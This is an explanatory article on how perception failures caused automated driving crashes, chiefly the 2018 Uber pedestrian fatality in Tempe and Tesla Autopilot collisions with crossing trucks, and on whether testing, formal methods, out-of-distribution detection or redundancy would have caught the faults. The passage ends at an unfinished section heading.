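# Perception failures in automated driving crashes as evidence about assurance methods

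## How automated cars perceive the road and what four assurance methods promise

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Its perception component turns sensor signals into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". The rest of the system relies on that list, so if a stopped truck is missing from it or labeled as an overhead sign, sound planning and good brakes will not prevent the collision.

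The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, has published detailed records of crashes in which perception failed. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car's software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and then kept changing its label for her. Engineers use assurance methods, such as testing, formal methods, out-of-distribution detection and redundancy, to gain justified confidence in a system. The NTSB's records are detailed enough to ask whether any of these four methods would have caught the fault.

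### Who is driving

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For crash analysis, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road, notice hazards and take over when the automation fails. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes this to the public as "You Drive, You Monitor." Some Level 2 systems are hands-free, but they still count as driver assistance. Ford's BlueCruise, described in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph.

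A system at Level 3 or above performs the whole driving task while it is on, and is usually called an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver but works only within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car would work everywhere. According to NHTSA, no car on sale in the United States is self-driving. Companies instead run automated cars as fleets, often with a test operator behind the wheel during development. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which its engineers intend it to work.

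The significance of a perception failure depends on the car's level of automation. SAE's standard describes Level 2 systems as capable of only limited detection of objects and events, so they are expected to miss some objects, and the driver is supposed to respond when they do. In a driverless car, nobody is there to respond to what the system misses.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail, which makes it the best sensor for labelling objects and reading signs and lane markings. Its image does not record depth, so without a second sensor, software has to infer distance from the picture and speed from the way the picture changes between frames. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the missing depth as the main reason for pairing cameras with lidar.

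Lidar emits laser pulses and times their reflections, by day or night. The distance to an object is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, and thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. The points spread out with range, so two beams 0.4 degrees apart are 70 centimetres apart at 100 metres. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving perception, lists these gaps between scan layers among lidar's drawbacks, along with poor detection of dark or mirror-like objects.

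Radar does the same with radio waves, but it also measures speed directly, which the other two sensors do not. A reflection from an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect), and the closing speed equals half the wavelength multiplied by that frequency shift. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with camera and lidar systems, which have to work out motion by matching objects or shapes across successive frames and can go wrong when something blocks the view. Radar's resolution is coarse, however, and although metal reflects radar strongly, wood is nearly transparent to it. Doppler also captures only motion along the line of sight, so it gives almost no sign that a pedestrian straight ahead is walking across the road. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes mounting two radars side by side and combining measurements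 along their different lines of sight to obtain the full velocity.

The ratings below for rain, fog and night come from *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025). They are rough judgments of performance, not measurements.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Software must infer | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, brightness, shape in the image | Distance, speed | Poor | Poor | Medium |
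| Lidar | Distance, three-dimensional shape | Speed | Medium | Poor | High |
| Radar | Distance, speed along the line of sight | Sideways motion, fine shape | High | High | High |

Radar has long had trouble detecting stopped vehicles, one of the most dangerous things a car can meet on a dark highway, even though this table makes it look like the sensor to trust there. The trouble comes from the Doppler shift, the same measurement that makes radar useful, which gives an object's closing speed. To a car travelling at speed *v*, every fixed object straight ahead approaches at *v*, and a fixed object at an angle θ to the side approaches at *v* cos θ. Doppler therefore separates a moving truck from the scenery very well but can't distinguish a stopped truck from it. Fang and colleagues point out that buildings and parked vehicles alike produce Doppler shifts when the radar itself is moving.

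Radar could still use height to tell a stopped car from a bridge, but conventional automotive radar measures height badly or not at all. In *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) attribute this to the sensor's small vertical opening angle. At a range of 100 metres, a bridge whose underside is 5 metres above the radar is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal. They cite a driving campaign by the company comma.ai in which overhead structures set off two of the ten automatic braking events where the human driver had not intervened. Ten events is a small sample, but the problem was familiar enough that an international safety standard added a metal bridge to its test plan.

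A false alarm of this kind can make a car brake hard on a clear highway with traffic behind it, so some manufacturers discount returns from stationary objects. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, even if they detect it. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the system this way because it can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars. Newer "4D" radars address the cause of the problem by measuring height, but they have not eliminated it because returns are still sparse and height estimates imprecise. Stray reflections can also create false objects or hide real ones, according to Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*.

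### From signals to braking

An automated car processes sensor data in several steps before it brakes, and a fault at any of them can look the same from outside the car. Detection registers that something is there. In a radar, Scholtes and Eckstein explain, this begins with single points, which software groups into clusters that probably belong to one object. Classification labels the object. Tracking then links its positions over time. The tracker uses an object's past positions to predict where it should be at the next scan, looks for a new detection near that spot and, if it finds one, adds it to the object's record, called the tracking history. With a camera or lidar, speed estimates usually come from this history, so when the history is lost, the car briefly has no estimate of the object's speed or heading.

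Scholtes and Eckstein divide perception errors into errors of state, class and existence. A state error is a wrong position or speed, a class error is a wrong label, and an existence error is a missed or phantom object. The distinction is useful because "failed to see" in crash records may mean any of these.

A car with several kinds of sensor also has to combine their data, which is called sensor fusion. Wei and colleagues classify fusion methods by when this happens. Early fusion merges the raw data before interpreting it. Intermediate fusion first extracts features, such as edges, shapes and clusters, from each sensor's data and then merges those. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then reconciles the results, using a rule such as a vote to settle disagreements. A late-fusion system can therefore reject one sensor's correct detection because another sensor detected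 nothing.

Next, the software predicts each object's path, usually from both its label and its past movement. It may expect an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and adjust the forecast to fit the object's recent movement. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong forecast even when the measured position is right. The planner compares the forecasts with the car's own intended path and slows or steers the car if they cross.

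Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a simple but complete system built on a golf cart. The radar must detect an object in three consecutive updates before the software treats it as real. The software then crops the matching patch of the camera image and checks whether enough of its pixels lie on visual edges, since real obstacles have more edges than empty road. Finally, it divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes if that is under 3.5 seconds.

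The camera check's errors depend on what share of pixels counts as "enough". With the threshold at 2.5 percent, the check missed 1 of 159 real obstacles but wrongly confirmed 80 of 158 patches with no obstacle in them. At 8 percent, false confirmations fell to 24 and misses rose to 29. Akula and colleagues chose the lower threshold. The cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three runs where the object stood safely outside its path. One person labelled the images and the cart never went faster than about 30 km/h in the staged runs, so the figures are weak evidence about highway driving. But every method that relies on an alarm has to trade misses against false alarms.

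### The two agencies behind the evidence

Most of the public evidence on these crashes comes from two US bodies with different jobs. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. It often names human behaviour as the probable cause. In 2024, a Ford using the BlueCruise system hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the system's failure to detect the car as a contributing one. Readers studying the perception fault therefore need to look beyond the probable cause to the recorded sensor data.

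The NTSB can make safety recommendations but cannot enforce them. In 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. In April 2026 the NTSB's summary of its work in this field, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, still listed NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

As the regulator, NHTSA sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected safety defects and oversees the recalls through which manufacturers must fix them. It therefore asks whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, which is a narrower question than the NTSB's but has more legal force. To find possible defects, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance.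 For Level 2, the order covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the event and which involved, for example, a death, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to collect these reports for three more years.

### Four assurance methods

Testing means running the system, or part of it, in chosen situations and checking what it does. Engineers test in simulation, on closed tracks, on recorded sensor data and on public roads, mostly before deployment. A test gives direct evidence about the real software, but only for the situations it covers. Driving very long distances and counting crashes does not remove this limit. Scholtes and Eckstein call purely statistical validation insufficient and describe a shift to scenario-based testing, in which engineers construct cases likely to be hard.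 In 2021 they found that such scenarios mostly challenged a car's planning and control and did little to test what its sensors might miss.

Engineers using formal methods state a required property mathematically, then prove that a design has it or use software to check a design or a recorded run against it. A property might require that whenever the gap to an object in the car's path is no larger than the stopping distance, a brake command follows within 0.2 seconds. A proof covers every case the mathematical model allows, including cases no tester thought of, and is done before deployment. Software can also check the same property while the car drives. The weakness is that the model may not match the road. If "object" in the property means an entry on the perception system's list, the property can hold while the car drives into something that was never on the list.

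Out-of-distribution detection runs while the car is driving. Modern perception relies on neural networks, which learn from large sets of example images or scans and return an answer for any input, even one unlike those examples. An out-of-distribution monitor scores how far the current input differs from the training examples and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. The alarm is meant to let the car slow down or hand over control when its perception may be unreliable. Degradation detection is a related but simpler check of whether a sensor, usually a camera, can still form a usable picture through glare, dirt or fog.

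Redundancy is a second sensor, system or person able to prevent the crash when the first fails. Designers build it in beforehand, but it operates on the road. Two detectors together can miss far fewer obstacles than either alone. If each misses one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Independence is hard to achieve because fog degrades cameras and lidar together, and a tired driver who trusts the automation is least attentive when it has been working well.

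### When a method catches a failure

An assurance method should count as catching a failure only if it would have exposed the fault before deployment, or raised an alarm on the road early enough for the car to act. This standard is stricter than the easy claim after a crash that more testing would have prevented it. Meeting the standard requires four conditions to hold at once.

1. Someone had stated the required behaviour beforehand, or could have. With hindsight anyone can write the rule that fits the crash. The fair question is whether a competent engineer would have written it without knowing about the crash.
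2. The method would have met the relevant condition, meaning the speed, the light, the kind of object or the sequence of events that set off the fault. When Ford built the cars in its 2024 crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that rates new cars, tested automatic braking at no more than 25 mph, as the NTSB notes. A pass at that speed is silent about 70.
3. The fault would have shown in time. For a test or a proof, this means before the car reached public roads. For a monitor or a backup system, it means with enough road left.
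4. Someone or something would have acted on it. A test report that nobody follows up fails here, and so does a warning chime for a driver looking at a phone.

"Enough road" has a definite size. A car covers ground at full speed during the delay before its brakes bite, and then needs more to shed its speed:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *d* is the stopping distance, *v* the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The second term grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The NTSB gives the example of a car travelling at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second) on a dry, level road, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared. The car travels 5.5 metres during the delay and 39.2 metres while braking, about 45 metres (146 feet) in all.

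Dividing the formula by *v* gives the deadline for an alarm. For braking alone to prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, the alarm must come at least *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the car, at unchanged speed, would hit it. In the same example, that is 1.6 seconds if the alarm goes to a computer that needs 0.2 seconds to start braking, and 2.9 seconds if it goes to a human who needs 1.5. A later alarm may still lower the speed of the impact.

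## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where a detected pedestrian was repeatedly reclassified

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running an automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, about 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

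Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data and a record of how the software had labelled Herzberg, where it predicted she would go and how it planned to respond. The system logged no sensor faults on the trip. Radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, which left ample room to stop.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table condenses the timeline the NTSB built from this data. The software used the label "other" for unknown objects. The road had two lanes for traffic going straight. The car was in the right lane, and Herzberg had to cross the left lane to reach it.

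| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Radar makes the first detection and estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Software treats her as a new object, with no history or speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | None; the path does not cross the car's |
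| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Static after each change; along the left lane when a label holds | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second hold on braking begins |
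| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 39 mph over the last four seconds before impact, mostly because the software had started slowing for a planned right turn at the next intersection rather than for Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

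### An unstable label

Scholtes and Eckstein distinguish between errors of existence, class and state. Herzberg was on the system's object list almost continuously from 5.6 seconds before impact, so the first error was one of class. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

The NTSB does not explain why the label was so unstable, remarking only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in automated cars, attributes the instability to conflicting sensor data about whether a pedestrian was there. The timeline gives this explanation limited support. Radar and lidar did produce different labels at 5.6 and 5.2 seconds, but the NTSB attributes every later label to lidar alone, so the instability was mostly within one sensor's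 attributed output. Conflicting data may still have contributed, because Uber's software classified objects by fusing lidar, radar and camera data under a priority scheme, and the timeline records only the result.

The cameras may have contributed little. Herzberg becomes visible in the system's forward camera recording only about two seconds before impact, though NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility to the naked eye considerably better than in the video. Radar was poorly suited to measuring the sideways movement that took her into the car's path.

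Mislabeling a pedestrian does not have to lead to a fatal crash, since a car should avoid hitting a bicycle as much as a person. In Uber's design, though, the label also determined how the software used its earlier measurements of the object.

### How the software lost her path

To predict an object's movement, Uber's software first assigned the object a goal, such as continuing along a traffic lane, based on its label and location. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths.

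When the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Ryan and colleagues (2024), analyzing who was responsible for the crash in *What's my role?*, wrote that each change lost the information about the pedestrian's path. The software then predicted the movement of an object that had been crossing the road steadily for seconds as if it had just appeared. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that the software could therefore have no rule for braking on a collision course regardless of what the object was.

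The loss of tracking history at each reclassification only partly explains why the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, her label stayed at "other", long enough for the software to collect several positions, but it still predicted that she would remain where she was. A separate rule gave "other" objects no goal and treated their current location as fixed. The software counted them as possible obstacles only if that location was directly in the car's path, so it did not count an unidentified object moving towards the car's lane until the object got there.

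The goals the software assigned to objects also caused errors. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the "vehicle" label had lasted 0.3 seconds, which gave the software some history, but it still predicted travel along the left lane. The same thing happened with "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds. With so little history, the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes evidently outweighed any sideways movement the sensors had measured. A longer history might have corrected the prediction, but no label except "other" lasted long enough to tell until it was too late.

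A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that a straight line through two of the early, discarded positions was enough to predict a collision. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the curb, so she had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would cover another 7 metres in the remaining 3.9 seconds, which would take her across the 4.1-metre left lane and nearly 3 metres into the car's lane. That is slightly right of the lane's centre, and the damage to the Volvo was also slightly right of centre, though the positions are approximate and the agreement is partly luck.

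The prediction error also undermined the software's only evasive plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right. That would have made sense for a static object, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car towards the space she was about to occupy. The plan was no longer workable 0.3 seconds later.

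At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software labelled her a bicycle again and placed her predicted path in the car's travel lane. It finally detected an emergency because she was by then in front of the car, not because it had correctly predicted her path.

### Could the car recognise jaywalkers?

Much of the press coverage gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted a statement in an NTSB document that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeated the claim. All three drew on documents that the NTSB released two weeks before it adopted its final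 report.

The final report gives this version some support. In the summary after its timeline, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more detailed and precise description of path prediction in Section 1.5.5.2, the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it might still predict from their observed velocities that they would cross midblock, "when they were continually detected and classified as pedestrians".

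If the software could not label anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, the second of these passages describes something that never happened. The NTSB's analysis chapter supports the second passage, describing a system that "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and so depended on consistent tracking and classification. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the timeline, contains both the sweeping sentence and the exception. The better-supported reading is that the car had a pedestrian label and a way of predicting a jaywalker's path, but the prediction required a steady label, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It is unclear whether her distance from a crosswalk also made that label less likely.

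Adding a category for jaywalkers, the repair implied by the popular version, would not have fixed the fault, because a jaywalking goal does nothing for a pedestrian whom the software is calling a vehicle. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock and so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. The second change protects against all kinds of unstable labels, including those unrelated to jaywalking.

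Ladkin, writing from a press account, thought that a decent hazard identification, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, would have found both the poor choice of categories and the discarded history. This judgment deserves some caution because it was made after the crash, but the case for it is stronger than usual because Uber already knew about jaywalking pedestrians. The company trained its operators to handle them, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

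### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds, with the emergency recognised, the software did not brake. Uber had designed it to wait.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit controlled how abruptly the brakes could come on. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took control.

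If the danger remained after the one-second delay and braking within the set limits could still prevent a collision, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not apply maximum braking just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator grabbed the wheel.

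Two early accounts differ from the final report. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, puts the recognition of danger at 1.3 seconds before impact and gives Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report puts it at 1.2 seconds and shows that the software could brake in an emergency, but only under certain conditions. IEEE Spectrum describes the car as alerting the operator when the one-second hold on braking began. According to the final report, she received no alert at that point, so she had no warning during the second that Uber had reserved partly for her to act.

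Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the hold to keep false alarms from setting off extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry. Ladkin notes that a car that slams on its brakes where a human would not is likely to get hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records do not show how many of those followed needless braking, if any.

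The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but objected to combining this with a rule against braking to make a crash less severe. That rule is hard to justify as a guard against false alarms, because by the time it applied, the software had already taken a second to confirm the hazard. A short critique, *Uber Self-Driving Crash*, points out that people are far more likely to survive a crash at a lower speed, so hard braking is worthwhile even when the car cannot stop in time.

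### How late a correct prediction could have come

Uber's limits determine how early the software needed to know where Herzberg was going. Take a car approaching at a constant 20 metres per second (44.7 mph, almost exactly the Volvo's speed), which must come to a full stop before reaching her. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared from the first instant, it would need

*v*² / (2*a*) = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres,

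which the car covers in 1.4 seconds at its approach speed.

The jerk limit makes the stop much longer. Building up from zero to 7 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second cubed takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. During that time the car loses only 4.9 metres per second of its speed and travels

*vt* − *jt*³/6 = 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 25.7 metres,

where *j* is the jerk. It then has 15.1 metres per second left to lose at full deceleration, which takes another 16.3 metres. The total is 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel at the approach speed.

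The Volvo's recorded speeds put it about 48 metres away at 2.5 seconds before impact. If the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path at that moment, the car could still have stopped in time without any change to Uber's braking limits. That would have left only 6 metres, or 0.3 seconds, for the software to compute a plan and the brakes to respond. Avoiding the crash did not strictly require a full stop, however, because Herzberg was walking out of the car's path and a car that arrived a little later might have missed her.

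By 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had been detecting the pedestrian for 3.1 seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, a straight line through her positions already led into the car's lane. The Volvo was then 74 metres away and could have stopped with about 30 metres to spare.

The same calculation shows a weakness in action suppression. For a stationary obstacle ahead of a car at this speed, an emergency in Uber's sense begins when less than 42 metres remain and the car cannot steer around it. The car then travels another 20 metres during the hold, leaving less than 22, so it has even less room for a stop that was already impossible. Braking after the hold could prevent the collision only if the obstacle moved, the first estimate was wrong or another path opened up. Under this design, the operator was the only protection against a real, stationary hazard that the software recognised late.

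Removing the hold alone would not have saved Herzberg. When the hold began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from her. If the software had braked immediately within its limits on deceleration and jerk, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39, depending on how one counts the slowing already under way for the turn. If it could have reached a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared at once, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes, but they indicate that the jerk limit added more to the impact speed at this stage than the deceleration limit did. After the crash, Uber abolished the hold, allowed braking to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. At 20 metres per second, the higher jerk limit shortens the stopping distance from 42 metres to 32.

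### The operator and the company

Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking during automated driving and had removed the second operator from its cars some months earlier. This left one operator to catch whatever the software missed, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The inward-facing camera shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction.

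The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Its investigators found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg after the system detected her, and they judged the street lighting sufficient. They acknowledged that even a good driver might not have noticed her before the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane. The NTSB therefore estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking.

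The lower figure is conservative. It appears to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available, which ignores the fact that a braking car takes longer to reach a given point than one travelling at full speed. Tempe police measured an achievable deceleration of 0.92 g at the site. At that rate the car would stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres, so an operator who saw Herzberg as the road straightened would have had more than 2.5 seconds to begin braking hard.

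The evidence on visibility is weaker. In a police test four days later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Someone moving slowly and looking for a person will see one sooner than an unsuspecting driver at 45 mph. Visual Expert, a site that publishes a human-factors review of the crash, calls the police tests misguided and both official reports severely flawed. It faults the police in particular for ignoring research on how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. The NTSB did consider this research, and described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention when a person monitors a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

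In the NTSB's view, Uber should have planned for the operator's inattention. The company recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers before the crash. Uber had reason to review them, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Its automated driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for managing safety but had no experience in safety management.

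The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It traced three contributing failures at Uber to an inadequate safety culture: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

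That statement does not mention a software fault. In a separate finding, the NTSB said Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known types of limitations in its system, including the inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. A midblock crossing was foreseeable on a route the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB treated misclassification as something to expect from a system under development and faulted the company for having too few safeguards against it. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the crash, similarly ranks the technical faults second. It argues that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so the primary fault lay in the arrangements for the safety driver, for which Uber's management was responsible.

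According to Ryan and colleagues, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator, however, later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

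## Tesla collisions with trucks crossing the road

In two fatal crashes in Florida, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph drove under the side of a trailer that was crossing its path. Neither car treated the truck as a hazard, warned its driver or braked. The software in the Tempe crash, by contrast, detected the pedestrian but mishandled its measurements of her.

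Both drivers were using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead in the same lane, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cars also had forward collision warning and AEB, which work whether or not Autopilot is on.

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, aged 40, was travelling east in a 2015 Model S on US Highway 27A, a divided four-lane road with a 65 mph limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

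The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's stored data. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and Brown had last engaged it about six minutes before the crash. His final input, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, raised the cruising speed to 74 mph. While Autopilot was on, the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel, six of which escalated to an audible chime. The data show no braking or steering by the car or driver before the collision.

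Brown had plenty of time to see the truck. The NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet (345 metres) over a crest in the road, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the regulator's defect investigation, gives a time of seven seconds or more. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018) describes tests at the site with similar vehicles. The test driver began to see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and saw all of it from 961 feet, which at 74 mph take 13.1 and 8.9 seconds to cover.

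A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 g needs 3.2 seconds of warning to stop from that speed. Even the shortest estimate is more than twice that. But the estimates cover the whole time the truck was in view, including when it was still in its turn lane or the median and not yet an obstacle. That matters more for an automatic system, which has to react to what is in the car's path, than for a driver who can guess that a truck in a turn lane is about to turn.

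### Bright sky, overhead signs and the backs of cars

Tesla's first public explanation, in a statement that WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, was that both Brown and the car had missed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". The scene fits this account reasonably well. The sun was high and behind the car, so it lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera, and a sunlit white surface has little contrast with a bright sky. A witness said that glare was not a problem, but contrast can be low without glare. There is no direct evidence either way, because the images that investigators recovered from the car did not include the crash.

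According to NHTSA's report, the camera system used Mobileye's EyeQ3 image-processing chip. The chip recognised vehicles by drawing on a large set of images of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not a true target in that dataset. On this account, the camera system might well have failed to classify the trailer as a vehicle on an overcast day too.

Neither explanation applies to the radar, which doesn't need contrast. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in a tweet quoted by SiliconANGLE that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign to avoid false braking events". A trailer seen from the side is easy to confuse with a sign because it is a wide metal surface with open space beneath it, and a radar that measures height poorly cannot determine whether a car would fit under it. Doppler does not help, because a truck crossing at right angles barely moves along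 the radar's line of sight and so looks as stationary as a sign.

Tesla was less certain in private. In July 2016 it told US Senate staff that it was considering two explanations, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the software had discounted the reading. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016) reported that Tesla declined to discuss the briefing except to deny having suggested that the cameras or radar "caused" the crash.

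If the sensors missed the trailer, the car needed better detection, but if the software discarded a correct radar measurement, it needed a better rule for telling trailers from signs. The NTSB could not determine which had happened. It found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, but the missing record is consistent with both explanations. Only Tesla's proprietary software could read the data, so investigators depended on the company to retrieve and interpret them.

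The NTSB's announcement of its findings, reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, said the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". The final report changed "could not" to "did not". The later wording is safer because evidence of what happened on one afternoon doesn't establish what the sensors were capable of.

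### Automatic braking for rear-end crashes

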